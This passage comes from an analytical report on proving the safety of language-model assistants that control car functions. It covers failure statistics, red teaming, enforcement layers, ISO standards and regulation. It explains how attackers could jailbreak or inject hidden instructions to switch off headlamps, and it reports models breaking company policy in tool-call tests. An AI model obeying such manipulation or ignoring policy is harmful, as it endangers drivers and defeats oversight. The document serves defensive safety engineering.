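The bound is higher when a test produces failures. In the tests by Afroze and colleagues, GPT-4o and Gemini Flash each made two false executes in the 161 scenarios where one was possible. The observed rate is 1.2 per cent, but the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound is about 3.9 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro made three false executes, so its upper bound is just under 5 per cent.

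Even the small Llama model that avoided false executes by refusing nearly everything has a bound of 1.8 per cent. With 161 trials, no assistant could have a bound below that, including one that never carries out a command.

These bounds also assume the scenarios are a random sample, but Afroze and colleagues deliberately wrote difficult ones. The 3.9 per cent therefore shows how imprecise a test of this size is, and shouldn't be read as the highest plausible error rate on the road.

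### From one car to a fleet

Cockpit AI in Chinese electric and plug-in hybrid cars that cost more than 200,000 yuan handles over 30 million interactions a day, according to Gasgoo's *China introduces first evaluation system for grading intelligent cockpit AI capabilities* (2026), which cites the research centre CATARC. If one interaction in a million goes wrong, that makes about 30 errors a day, or 11,000 a year. These cars reach three million interactions, the number in the hypothetical test, in less than two and a half hours.

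Keeping errors below one a year in this part of the market would require an error rate below about one in 11 billion. Demonstrating that rate in advance would take about 33 billion trials without an error, equal to three years of use by all these cars.

The 30 daily errors cover every kind of interaction, and most would be harmless, such as playing the wrong song or suggesting a restaurant that has closed. ISO allows engineers to account for this by multiplying the rate of dangerous behaviour by the probabilities that the car is in a situation where the behaviour can do harm, that nobody regains control in time, and that the result is severe enough to count.

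In an example with invented numbers, one error in 100 turns off the headlamps, which happens 0.3 times a day. If 2 per cent of these cases occur on unlit motorways and half of the drivers there fail to recover, there is about one crash a year. But people mostly talk about lamps when it is dark, so the share on unlit motorways may be higher. If it is 20 per cent, there are about 11 crashes a year. Reichenbächer and colleagues note that engineers have to consider this kind of dependence before they argue that low exposure means low risk.

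A person who manipulates the assistant can change all of these numbers.

### Why the bound doesn't apply to an attacker

The bound is useful only if the test requests resemble the real ones. More precisely, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) states that each test case must be as likely in the test as in operation. An attacker looks for the worst request rather than drawing one at random from normal use.

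Suppose an odd phrase always turns off the headlamps, and customers happen to use it once in ten million requests. A test of three million randomly chosen requests has a 74 per cent chance of missing it. A pass would be correct, because the assistant's failure rate in ordinary use is a tenth of the one-in-a-million target, but anyone who knows the phrase could turn off the headlamps every time.

An attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 1 per cent, that chance is about 10 per cent after 10 attempts, 63 per cent after 100 and 95 per cent after 300. At ten seconds each, 100 spoken attempts take 17 minutes, less time than many motorway journeys. At Gray Swan's per-attempt success rates for chemical weapons, 5.7 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 per cent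 for GPT-6.2 Astra, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 12 and 50 independent attempts respectively.

Real attempts aren't fully independent. If one wording in 100 always works and the others never do, repeating a single wording 100 times is no better than trying it once. Trying 100 wordings chosen at random gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Language models fall somewhere between these two cases. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, where they put the same 313 harmful requests to five small models without any jailbreak. They compared each model's single most likely answer with 10,000 answers in which the model chose its words partly at random, as chatbots usually do.

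| Model | Requests with a harmful most likely answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For most requests to Olmo, even 10,000 repetitions produced nothing harmful. But a test with one answer per request would have missed most of the weaknesses in the other models. Afroze and colleagues used a setting that makes a model give its most likely answer, so their results might overstate the safety of an assistant whose answers vary.

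A phrase that manipulates the assistant in one car probably works in every car with the same language model, instructions and software, whereas a worn part fails in one car at a time. If someone publishes the phrase and one driver in 1,000 tries it, a fleet of a million cars has 1,000 failures within days. People do try such things, as Chinese drivers did after the Lynk & Co crash.

All of this evidence describes one version of the assistant. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small software changes can significantly alter its behaviour, so results from an earlier version may no longer be representative. Feakins and colleagues cite research in which further training on seemingly harmless data, such as mathematical symbols, had unintended effects on a model's behaviour. This is a particular problem for a carmaker that buys its language model. If the supplier changes the model every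 month, the carmaker has to repeat the tests every month or explain why the old results still apply.

### Red teaming with a stated budget

A carmaker can hire people to attack the assistant before criminals or passengers do, a practice called red teaming. The results are useful as evidence only if they include how much effort the testers made. "Our testers failed to turn off the headlamps" could describe one afternoon's work. It is much more informative to report that five specialists who knew the assistant's standing instructions failed after 200 hours each.

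This supports a claim about how much effort an attack takes, but not about how likely an attack is. A cybersecurity team could use it directly in the points method of a threat analysis, though the rating would be out of date as soon as somebody published a phrase that works.

A maker could try to estimate a probability by counting attackers instead of requests. If 59 people, chosen at random from everyone capable of such an attack, each fail within 40 hours, the maker can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of such people would succeed in that time. But if 1,000 capable people try, up to 50 could still succeed, and only one has to publish the phrase for others to use it. The calculation also requires a random sample of future attackers, which nobody can draw.

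In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them from Anthropic, found a way to learn more from failed attacks. They estimated the probability that each prompt would make the model produce the forbidden output, even if that probability was tiny. The highest probabilities rose in a regular way as the number of prompts grew, so they fitted a line to the ten highest values, after a mathematical transformation, and extended it to a much larger number of prompts. Using 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts.

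After testing 100 jailbreaks of a certain style that all failed, a carmaker could use this method to estimate whether 10,000 of them would include one that works. However, Jones and colleagues assume that the prompts in real use come from the same distribution as the test prompts and that attackers don't adapt. The forecast therefore covers more attempts of the same kind, but not new kinds of attack. Their forecasts for the single most dangerous prompt were also too low about a third of the time.

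### Covering families of phrases

Engineers can search more systematically by dividing possible requests into families. Suppose they list 10 verbs for turning something off, 8 names for lamps, 6 claims about who is speaking and 5 languages. A program can easily run all 2,400 combinations. For longer lists, engineers can use combinatorial testing, which ISO includes in the standard's bibliography. They test every pair of values, such as each verb with each lamp, instead of every combination. In this example, that takes at least 80 tests.

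Such a grid would have exposed the Zeekr problem if someone had put "all lights" on the list of lamps. The grid can support a claim that the maker has tested certain families, but not a claim that the list of families is complete. Testing one wording per family isn't enough, because Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

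A large number of generated prompts can also give false confidence. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that treating tests as independent can make reliability estimates "extremely optimistic". Suppose a maker generates three million prompts from 300 templates by changing names and word order. If all the prompts from a template succeed or fail together, the maker has effectively run 300 trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in a million.

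A very low failure probability for a given prompt can be measured with relatively few samples. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers much more often, then corrected for this by giving less weight to answers that the original model was unlikely to produce. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals, which carmakers rarely have, as Feakins and colleagues note. A carmaker could use it on an open model that runs in the car, but for a closed model the supplier would have to do it.

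### Counting failures after a fix

If a failure occurs during a long test, the maker will fix it and may want to restart the test from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains that this isn't always the cautious choice, as the statisticians Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997. Their more conservative rule is to keep the earlier successes, count the failure and assume the fix changed nothing.

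Suppose the target is one failure per million requests and the assistant fails after 500,000. Starting the test again would require three million requests without a failure. Continuing the test and counting the failure would require about 4.7 million requests in total, or 4.2 million more. If the failure had come after two million requests, starting again would be the stricter option, and a cautious maker would choose it.

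The maker should choose the rule before the test. Otherwise, it could stop after three million trials without a failure, but extend the test to 4.7 million if there is a single failure. An assistant whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would then pass 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent. Betschinske and colleagues warn against extending tests for this reason.

When a fix blocks one phrase, it is sensible to assume that the fix changed little, since the assistant might still respond to "every light" after the maker has blocked "all lights". A fix can also introduce new errors, so this assumption is not the worst case. It keeps a maker from being too optimistic about ordinary failures, but the resulting rate applies only to the kind of requests in the test and doesn't limit what an attacker can achieve with a different kind.

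### Watching the cars on the road

Field monitoring records what people actually say to an assistant, including real attacks, so it doesn't depend on predicting their words. For driving automation, Reichenbächer and colleagues give the example of recording cases where the driver unexpectedly takes over. The equivalent for an assistant might be recording cases where the driver turns the headlamps back on within seconds of a voice command turning them off.

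Monitoring a large fleet can find errors quickly. If there are 30 errors a day and the monitoring detects only one in ten, it has a 95 per cent chance of detecting at least one on the first day. The maker would also collect strong evidence about ordinary use. If no error were detected in 300 million interactions over ten days, the upper bound on the error rate would be one in 100 million, or one in ten million if the monitoring misses nine errors out of ten. Updating the model would put that evidence in doubt.

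The main disadvantage of monitoring is that the first failure happens to a customer. Monitoring is also much better at detecting a phrase that thousands of people try than a prompt injection against one person. That attack looks like an ordinary mistake unless the log includes the message that caused it. Keeping such messages creates a privacy problem, and Reichenbächer and colleagues also list storage and transmission capacity as limits on what cars can record.

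If a phrase has spread, the damage depends on how fast the maker can respond. Lynk & Co sent out a fix in about a day, but that fix only had to block one function. Retraining a language model to resist a new kind of jailbreak would probably take longer.

### Why perception is easier

A defender of SOTIF could object that cameras already pose the same problem. Engineers can't list every combination of rain, glare and unusual vehicles, or drive far enough to encounter them all. Becker and colleagues cite a rate of 43 lane-change crashes per billion miles on US highways. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an automated system causes fewer, engineers would need about 70 million miles without one. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to reduce this distance and found that all had substantial shortcomings and none could fully replace road testing.

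Engineers therefore combine driving with simulation. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes software that creates obstacle layouts, such as narrow passages, for a simulated navigation system. If a layout makes the system violate a safety limit, the software flags it as an Area 3 scenario and saves it so engineers can rerun it. A similar program could search for phrases that cause dangerous tool calls, and makers should probably use one.

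The objection is right that testing is still worthwhile in an open-ended world. But manipulation differs from natural hazards because people adapt to fixes. Even after engineers improve how a camera handles low sun, glare will be about as common next year as it was last year, so last year's test drives are still evidence. When a maker blocks a jailbreak, people who want to manipulate the assistant look for another method that the fix doesn't cover.

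Perception has the same problem when someone attacks it, for example with the printed signs that misled GPT-4o. The relevant difference is therefore between chance failures and deliberate attacks, not between images and language. A misheard request for the reading lamps happens by chance, so SOTIF's statistics suit it well. For the same headlamp command, a maker could report an upper bound on mistakes per million ordinary requests and, separately, how much effort skilled testers spent without managing to turn the headlamps off.

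## What limits on the assistant's authority can guarantee

A carmaker can get a stronger guarantee by limiting what the assistant can do than by testing it. If software outside the language model blocks every request the model makes to switch off the headlamps of a car moving in the dark, the model can't switch them off, however someone manipulates it. Test statistics can't guarantee that for phrases nobody has tried.

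### Four kinds of measure in ISO 21448

Clause 8 of ISO 21448 deals with reducing risks that engineers have already found. In the 2019 specification, ISO described this step as improving the function or restricting its use. In the 2022 standard, ISO lists four kinds of measure. For the headlamps, they could look like this:

- System modification: the maker improves the speech recognition, or adds a check between the model and the lamps.
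- Functional restriction: the assistant can no longer turn off the headlamps of a moving car, as after Lynk & Co's update.
- Handing over authority: the assistant leaves the decision to the driver, who has a light switch.
- Addressing reasonably foreseeable misuse: the maker ensures that vague requests such as "all lights" don't get round the restriction.

A restriction sets a firm limit only if the model isn't responsible for enforcing it.

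### A rule for the headlamps

Suppose a passenger has jailbroken the assistant on an unlit motorway. The car is travelling at 120 km/h, and the model generates the tool call `headlamps(state="off", reason="vehicle is parked")`. An enforcement layer could handle it like this:

1. The layer receives the call and ignores the stated reason, because the model wrote it.
2. It reads the speed from the wheel sensors, the outside light from a light sensor and the state of the low beam from the lamp controller.
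3. It looks up this combination of readings in a fixed table.
4. It refuses the call, and the lamps stay on.
5. It puts a fixed message on the display, because a manipulated model might tell the driver anything.

The table could be as short as this:

| Speed | Outside light | Low beam | Response to "headlamps off" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | Bright or dark | On | Switch off |
| Above zero | Bright | On | Switch off |
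| Above zero | Dark | On | Refuse |
| Zero or above | Bright or dark | Off | Nothing to do |
| Any reading missing | | | Refuse |

Each of the three readings has three possible values, counting "missing", so there are 27 combinations. The layer switches the lamps off in only three of them. Requests to turn the lamps on always go through.

The table isn't enough by itself, because conditions can change after the decision. A driver might turn the lamps off in sunshine and then enter a tunnel, which a filter that reads only the driver's words can't detect. The layer therefore needs a second rule that cancels the assistant's command and turns the low beam back on when the car is moving in the dark or a reading goes missing. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) explains why one check is rarely enough. Software can check some safety claims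 from the instructions alone, others only with current sensor data, and others only continuously while the equipment operates.

Daytime fog is another problem, since a light sensor may report it as bright. Lynk & Co's rule applies whenever the car is moving, regardless of the light. That seems better than the table above, because few drivers need to turn off their headlamps by voice at speed, and the layer depends on one fewer sensor.

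### What engineers can prove about the rule

People can phrase a request in an unlimited number of ways, but the layer receives only a request for "off" and three readings. Suppose it measures speed in whole kilometres per hour up to 250 and light in 256 steps, and the third reading has two possible values. Counting a "missing" value for each reading, there are 252 × 257 × 3 = 194,292 combinations, and a program can test all of them in seconds. Repeating a request doesn't help an attacker, because the layer gives the same answer to the 300th request as to the first.

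This only proves a claim about the layer. A safety case for the headlamps would also need others, with different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| The layer never passes on "off" when its readings show a car moving in the dark | Exhaustive test or mathematical proof |
| The assistant has no other route to the lamps | Review of the vehicle's network and software |
| The speed and light readings are correct | Ordinary ISO 26262 work on the sensors |
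| The assistant understands which lamps the driver means | Statistical tests only |

The second claim is easy to get wrong because a "camping mode" or a light show might also turn off the low beam, and a rule for the headlamp tool wouldn't apply to other tools. The check therefore belongs directly in front of the lamp controller, where every command from the assistant has to pass.

The best experimental evidence for such a layer comes from office and customer-service software. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a program that turns a company's written policy into fixed checks on tool calls. Like the headlamp layer, it never relies on the model's claims. In a simulated bank, hidden instructions in the data succeeded in 46.5 per cent of attempts without the checks and in none of 288 with them. Three rules covered the attackers' nine goals, seven of which could be blocked by checking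 whether the user had named the recipient of the payment.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), a study of similar checks, limits its guarantee to the action that a check blocks. The assistant can still fail to complete the task after that.

Not every system of fixed checks works as a barrier. Bouchekir and colleagues built theirs to improve a model's answers in the CAR-bench competition. If a check crashes, the software continues as if it had found nothing wrong. The model also gets a final chance to revise a faulty draft, and the result goes out unchecked. This is reasonable in a competition, where blocking a good answer loses points, but a headlamp layer has to refuse when a check fails. It also has to be fast. Bouchekir and colleagues' system took 19.2 seconds per turn, compared with 3.2 for the baseline, while Yu and colleagues' checks take microseconds because they don't call a language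 model.

### How ISO 26262 would treat the model and the layer

AUTOSAR's example assigns ASIL B to the safety goal "Prevent total loss of low beam". A carmaker would want the enforcement layer to meet ASIL B and the language model to be rated QM, meaning that ordinary quality management is enough for it. ISO 26262 allows this under conditions set out in the 2011 edition of Part 9. The 2018 edition covers the same topics and adds example architectures, according to its contents list (ISO).

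One way to get there is ASIL decomposition. Engineers replace a safety requirement with two redundant ones and assign them to separate elements, which may then have lower ASILs. No Magic, a maker of engineering software, lists the permitted splits:

| Original ASIL | Permitted splits |
| --- | --- |
| D | C + A, B + B, or D + QM |
| C | B + A, or C + QM |
| B | A + A, or B + QM |
| A | A + QM |

If QM counts as 0 and ASIL A to D as 1 to 4, the two parts always add up to the original.

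A maker can't use A + A for the headlamps, even though the layer would then need only ASIL A. ISO requires each half to satisfy the original requirement by itself, so the language model alone would have to prevent the loss of the low beam, with the rigour of ASIL A, and no available test could show that it does. This leaves B + QM, so the layer has to meet ASIL B in full. The split doesn't make the layer any cheaper to develop, but it means the maker doesn't have to develop a language model to an ASIL.

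ISO also recommends giving the higher ASIL to the safety mechanism, because it is usually smaller and simpler than the function it protects. Here, the mechanism is a five-row table, which is far smaller and simpler than the language model.

ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electronics industry association, states that QM software must not perform safety functions at all. The clearest solution is therefore to assign the model no part of the safety goal and treat it only as a possible source of bad requests.

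#### Independence

The split is valid only if the two elements are sufficiently independent. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains that if they are not, both inherit the original ASIL. In that case, the maker would need a language model developed to ASIL B.

Engineers look for dependent failures, which Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* defines as failures whose joint probability isn't the product of their separate probabilities. One failure may cause the other, or both may have the same cause. Suppose the speed reading passes through the infotainment software to reach the layer. A fault there could disrupt the assistant and also give the layer a false speed of 0 km/h. ZVEI suggests plausibility checks for data that passes through QM software, and gives the example of a speed reading that suddenly drops to 0 km/h.

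ISO notes that duplicated software is generally not independent enough to justify a lower ASIL. This is a good argument against using a second copy of the language model as the checker, because a phrase that manipulates one copy may well manipulate the other.

#### Freedom from interference

Even a model with no safety task could disturb the layer by accident. Engineers have to show freedom from interference, meaning that the QM software can't make the safety software fail. ZVEI names three things that need protection: memory, timing and communication. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives a typical remedy for each:

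- A memory protection unit stops one program from overwriting another's data.
- A watchdog checks that each task runs in the right order and for the right length of time.
- End-to-end protection detects messages that other software has altered on the way.

Without this separation, all software on the same control unit has to meet the highest ASIL assigned to any part of it. If the model runs in a data centre and the layer runs next to the lamp controller, they share neither memory nor processor time, so the model can interfere with the layer only through the communication between them. A small model on a central vehicle computer would be harder to separate from the safety software that also runs there.

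These protections deal with faults and don't stop a manipulated tool call, so the layer still has to check the requested action in each message. ISO/SAE 21434 covers the case where an intruder changes the layer's software.

If switching off an element can't prevent the violation of a safety requirement, ISO also requires engineers to show that the remaining elements will be available when needed. For example, in a car whose lamps respond only to voice or a touchscreen, shutting down a faulty assistant could leave the driver without a way to turn them on. A physical light switch, discussed further in the next section, largely solves this problem.

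### Other ways to protect a function

Makers have several alternatives to an enforcement layer, and can combine them. These alternatives differ mainly in whether they still work once someone has manipulated the model.

| Safeguard | Does it hold against a manipulated model? | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removing the function | Yes, if the vehicle software also rejects the call | The driver loses voice control of it |
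| Enforcement layer | Yes, for the effects its rules cover | Gaps in the rules |
| Confirmation by physical button | Yes, if the signal bypasses the model | People confirm out of habit |
| Speaker recognition | Only against the wrong speaker | Driver's own jailbreak, hidden instructions |
| Filters on input and output | Partly | New wordings, harmless requests refused |
| System prompt | No | The jailbreak targets it directly |

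**Removing the function** is the simplest option. CleanTechnica's *Cars Shouldn’t Control Critical Safety Systems With Chatbots*, an opinion piece about the Lynk & Co crash, argues for it using the security principle of least privilege, which holds that a program should have only the access it needs. The software that receives tool calls also has to reject calls to the function, because deleting it from the tool list only changes the model's input text. The model could still produce the call if an attacker supplied the function's name and format.

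If a function is risky but useful to control by voice, a maker can require the driver to confirm it by pressing a button. The enforcement layer should supply the wording on the display that names the action. Otherwise a manipulated model could ask the driver to confirm "reading lamp off" while requesting to switch off the headlamps. A spoken "yes" is weaker confirmation, because a passenger or the radio could supply it. Bouchekir and colleagues' software checks the conversation for a "yes" before it lets the assistant open a window beyond 25 per cent with the air conditioning on. A confirmation button makes little sense for the headlamps, because the driver could use the light switch instead.

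Speaker recognition would stop a child who pretends to be the driver if it worked as reliably as Afroze and colleagues assumed in their benchmark. Even perfect recognition wouldn't stop a driver who jailbreaks the assistant or a hidden instruction in a message the driver has asked to hear.

Filters can remove known attacks and some obviously harmful answers. Yu and colleagues point out that filters and special training don't protect the last step, in which the tool carries out whatever the model requests. They cite a model trained to resist prompt injection that still followed 1.9 per cent of the attacks in AgentDojo, the test suite that includes their simulated bank.

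They also tested Progent, which uses a language model to write a set of permissions for each task and then enforces them with fixed code. In the bank tests, it cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 46.5 to 5.6 per cent. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved two requests to pay a bill. The user hadn't named the recipient's account, so the permissions couldn't exclude the attacker's. A driver who says "do what Anna's message says" would create the same problem, because the request doesn't name the function to allow.

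**The system prompt**, which contains the maker's standing instructions, is the weakest safeguard on the list. In Yu and colleagues' airline test, a model with 26 billion parameters had the company's policy in its instructions but broke it in 66.3 per cent of the calls that changed something, or 36.8 per cent on a more lenient reading of the rule about confirmation. Nobody was trying to manipulate the model. With the fixed checks, the rate fell to 2.6 per cent. The model wasn't one of the strongest available, and a better one would probably follow the policy more often, but compliance would still depend on the model.

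Safeguards that rely on the model are still worth having. An assistant that can apply the rules makes fewer requests that the layer has to refuse, and these safeguards may be the best available for spoken answers.

### What the layer cannot judge

An enforcement layer cannot stop an assistant from doing harm just by talking. If a manipulated assistant says that lane centring is on when it is off, there is no tool call to block. Yu and colleagues exclude speech from their checks. In the three AgentDojo suites other than banking, up to 3.6 per cent of attacks still succeeded, some of them through the assistant's words alone.

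A maker could have conventional software answer simple questions about the state of the car, such as "Is lane centring on?", from fixed texts. But a language model would still have to recognize these questions in free-form speech. Fixed rules can also limit distraction somewhat, for example by capping the volume or cutting off long answers, but they can't detect whether an answer is upsetting a child.

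**Permitted actions can be harmful in combination.** On a cold, wet night, an attacker could have the assistant turn off the air conditioning, set the air to recirculate and lower the fan. Each is an ordinary request, but together they may mist up the windscreen. The simulated bank had a similar weakness: the checks blocked every payment to the attacker's account, but in 8 of the 288 cases the model sent the money to another account the user had paid before, which the policy allowed.

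Engineers can write rules for combinations of actions they know about. One CAR-bench rule requires any window more than 20 per cent open to close when the air conditioning comes on. Bouchekir and colleagues' software works out the car's state after the proposed actions and lists any required actions that are missing. If the four windows are open by 25, 100, 0 and 10 per cent, it requires the first two to close. But CAR-bench's 58 tools make 1,653 pairs and 30,856 groups of three. Most of these combinations are harmless, and some of the tools only look up information, but someone still has to identify the harmful combinations.

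**Strict rules can block an urgent request.** A rule against opening windows at motorway speed could stop the assistant from letting smoke out of the cabin. The right response to missing data also differs between functions. If the speed reading disappears, the layer should keep the headlamps on but still allow the doors to unlock, because a crash might have destroyed the speed sensor and locked doors could trap people inside. The layer needs exceptions for emergencies, but every exception gives an attacker a condition to fake. A crash signal from the airbag system is a much safer basis for an exception than a spoken claim that there has been an accident.

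Rules can also interfere with ordinary use. In the bank, the assistant completed 79.2 per cent of normal tasks without the checks and 70.8 per cent with them, although with only 16 tasks this difference could be chance. One blocked payment was for a real bill, refused because the account number appeared only in the bill itself.

**New functions need new rules**, and carmakers can add functions with a software update. Yu and colleagues used a language model to draft the rules, which saves work but introduces errors. The model turned the instruction to authenticate users before any action into a rule that also blocked the two lookups needed for authentication, so no conversation could proceed. Automatic checks found 37 per cent of the draft rules for the airline unworkable and repaired or rejected them. A carmaker would have to review such drafts as carefully as any other safety requirement,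 and an ASIL B layer would need more evidence than Yu and colleagues' checks provide.

Bouchekir and colleagues report that their checks give no verdict when no rule covers the task. In a car, it is safer for the layer to refuse any call to a function that has no rule. If engineers forget to write a rule, the driver has to press a button instead, and the company learns of the omission from a complaint rather than a crash.

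## What evidence regulators require and could demand

No rule in force in the EU, the United States or China deals specifically with whether people can manipulate a car's assistant. General rules on cybersecurity, software updates and defects cover the car as a whole and sometimes apply to the assistant. New rules for self-driving cars require much more evidence, but they don't apply to a car just because it has an assistant.

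### Europe and the UN regulations

In the EU, a carmaker needs approval for each type of car before selling it. Many of the requirements come from UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) regulations, which countries outside Europe also apply.

UN Regulation No. 155, on cybersecurity, requires a carmaker to hold a certificate, valid for at most three years, for its system of managing cyber risks. For each type of car, the maker must also assess the risks, protect the car against them and test the protections. It must then report what its monitoring has found to the approval authority at least once a year. These duties are well suited to threats such as a hidden instruction that switches off the headlamps. However, the regulation contains no manipulation test that every assistant must pass, so much depends on the maker's own risk analysis, which may not consider that a driver could jailbreak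 the assistant.

UN Regulation No. 156 requires carmakers to determine, before each software update, whether the update affects any approved system and whether it adds functions the car lacked at approval. An update that lets a chatbot operate vehicle hardware for the first time clearly raises the second question, although the carmaker may conclude that the existing approval still holds. It is less clear whether the regulation applies when a supplier replaces a model in a data centre, because the software in the car stays the same.

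UN Regulation No. 171 covers systems that help with steering and speed, such as lane centring. UNECE (2024) explains in the introduction that drivers "always remain responsible" for controlling the car. A language assistant may be able to switch such a system on or off, though it is not one itself. A proposed amendment from April 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, includes clarifications on the repeatability of algorithms that don't follow fixed rules, and repeatability is also a problem for testers of language models.

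The UN's new rules for automated driving come closest to what an assistant would need. UNECE's vehicle forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve cars in advance, while Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries that don't. Both rely on a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. Makers also need audited safety management for the system's whole life, and their test environments, including simulations, must meet credibility criteria (UN News, 2026).

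Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts depended more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs. That approach would suit assistants, because nobody can list every sentence to test. But the rules cover only automated driving systems.

The EU AI Act's detailed requirements for high-risk AI don't apply directly to cars. Under the Act, a component is a safety component if its failure endangers people, which could well include an assistant that controls headlamps. In most products, such a component would have to meet the high-risk requirements. Cars are on a separate list, Section B of Annex I, so the European Commission instead has to take the requirements into account when it writes new rules under the vehicle legislation. The amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned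 when and how the high-risk requirements would apply, so they would make little difference to a carmaker.

### The United States

American carmakers certify that their cars meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards and don't need approval before selling them, though NHTSA can test the cars afterwards. Standard No. 101, on controls and displays, defines a control as the hand-operated part of a device, which excludes spoken commands. Standard No. 108, on lamps, requires a way to switch between low and high beam with a simple movement of the hand or foot. A car with an ordinary lever can meet this requirement even if its assistant turns the headlamps off on a motorway.

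Under the law on defects, a maker has to recall a car with a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, even if the car meets every standard. It has to notify NHTSA within five working days of determining that the defect exists. A fault like the one in the Lynk & Co Z20 would probably count as such a defect. But this law mostly applies after something has gone wrong, and doesn't require a maker to submit evidence about its assistant beforehand.

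NHTSA also requires makers to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. Using a voice assistant doesn't by itself make a crash reportable. According to GlobalAutoRegs, in October 2026 the agency gave the UN's working group a paper whose possible chapters included the safety case, the human-machine interface and data monitoring. So the agency is at least considering these kinds of evidence, though again for automated driving.

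### Physical controls and voice commands in China

A planned revision of GB 4094, China's mandatory standard for the symbols on car controls, would require physical controls for 19 functions. The 19 include turn signals, hazard lights, wipers and gear selection, according to *MIIT Proposes Mandatory Physical Buttons for 19 Driving Functions, Effective July 2027* (Internet Info Agency, 2026). *China Is Ditching Touchscreens For Essential Controls In New Cars* (Roepel, 2026) also lists lighting and defrosters, and reports that drivers should be able to find the controls without looking.

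The sources disagree on when the revision will take effect. City News Service and AutoTechInsight's *China plans to mandate physical controls for specific vehicle functions* gave 1 July 2026. That can't be right, because Internet Info Agency still described the revision as a draft in August, as did Roepel in September. Both expected it to take effect in July 2027.

The draft's own timetable is later still. SESEC's *MIIT Call for Comments on Five Mandatory Vehicle Standards* (2026), from an office that follows Chinese standards for European industry, gives 1 January 2027 as the proposed start for the whole standard. But the two clauses on physical controls would apply to new types of car only from the 13th month after that (roughly January 2028), and already approved types would have until the 19th month (roughly July 2028). The draft is better evidence than the news reports, although the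 ministry can still change the dates. The July 2027 date may come from the automated-driving standard, which was part of the same consultation.

A second proposal could bring the requirement forward. On 10 October 2026, four ministries published a draft notice on unusual vehicle designs and on testing. According to Global Times' *China proposes tougher vehicle designing, testing rules* (2026), key functions such as lights and wipers would have to keep physical controls, and makers seeking approval for new models would have to submit more design details from 1 January 2027.

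A physical switch helps the driver recover from a wrong command. Internet Info Agency cites simulated tests by Euro NCAP, Europe's crash-test and rating programme, in which drivers needed 1.2 seconds to turn on the hazard lights with a button and 4.7 seconds with a touchscreen. At 120 km/h, a car travels about 117 metres in the extra 3.5 seconds.

But a physical switch doesn't prevent the assistant from issuing a wrong command. The current standard, Standards of China's *GB 4094-2016* (2016), defines a control as something "operated manually by the driver". A newer, voluntary standard for connected cars, *GB/T 44298-2024* (2024), extends the definition to touch switches, which are also manual. If the revision keeps this definition, a car could have all 19 physical controls and still have an assistant that overrides some of them.

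A rule that limits voice commands would deal with the problem more directly. City News Service reported in March that new standards would cover spoken commands for high-risk functions such as headlights, braking and steering. A command to deactivate one of these functions in a moving car would either have no automatic effect or need a second confirmation and a physical action, such as pressing a button. City News Service expects the standards next year but didn't name them, so it is unclear which document will contain the rule or how it will define a high-risk function.

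### Other Chinese standards

Two standards with firm dates cover driving systems. GB 47955-2026 applies to driver assistance and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It combines track tests, road trials and a document review, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). GB 44721-2026 applies to automated driving at Levels 3 and 4 and takes effect on 1 July 2027. Such a system must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver, according to Chi's *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* (2026). Authorities will assess the company, review its safety case and run tests to confirm the results.

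A carmaker could install an easily manipulated assistant and still meet both standards, as long as the assistant doesn't interfere with the driving systems they cover. A one-year enforcement campaign that four ministries began in August is more relevant. The unofficial guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) reports that inspectors will check whether protections for AI safety are adequate, whether makers have assessed foreseeable misuse of innovative designs, and whether they keep complete logs for investigations. Inspectors could apply all three checks to an assistant. The guide was compiled with the help of language models and carries a warning that it is not authoritative, so the official notice should settle any dispute about details.

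The same guide lists six draft guidance documents on AI in cars, published on 10 November. One covers risk assessment and governance, and another covers information security. The six documents may eventually provide methods for testing assistants, but guidance of this kind isn't binding in China.

### Ratings that do not measure safety

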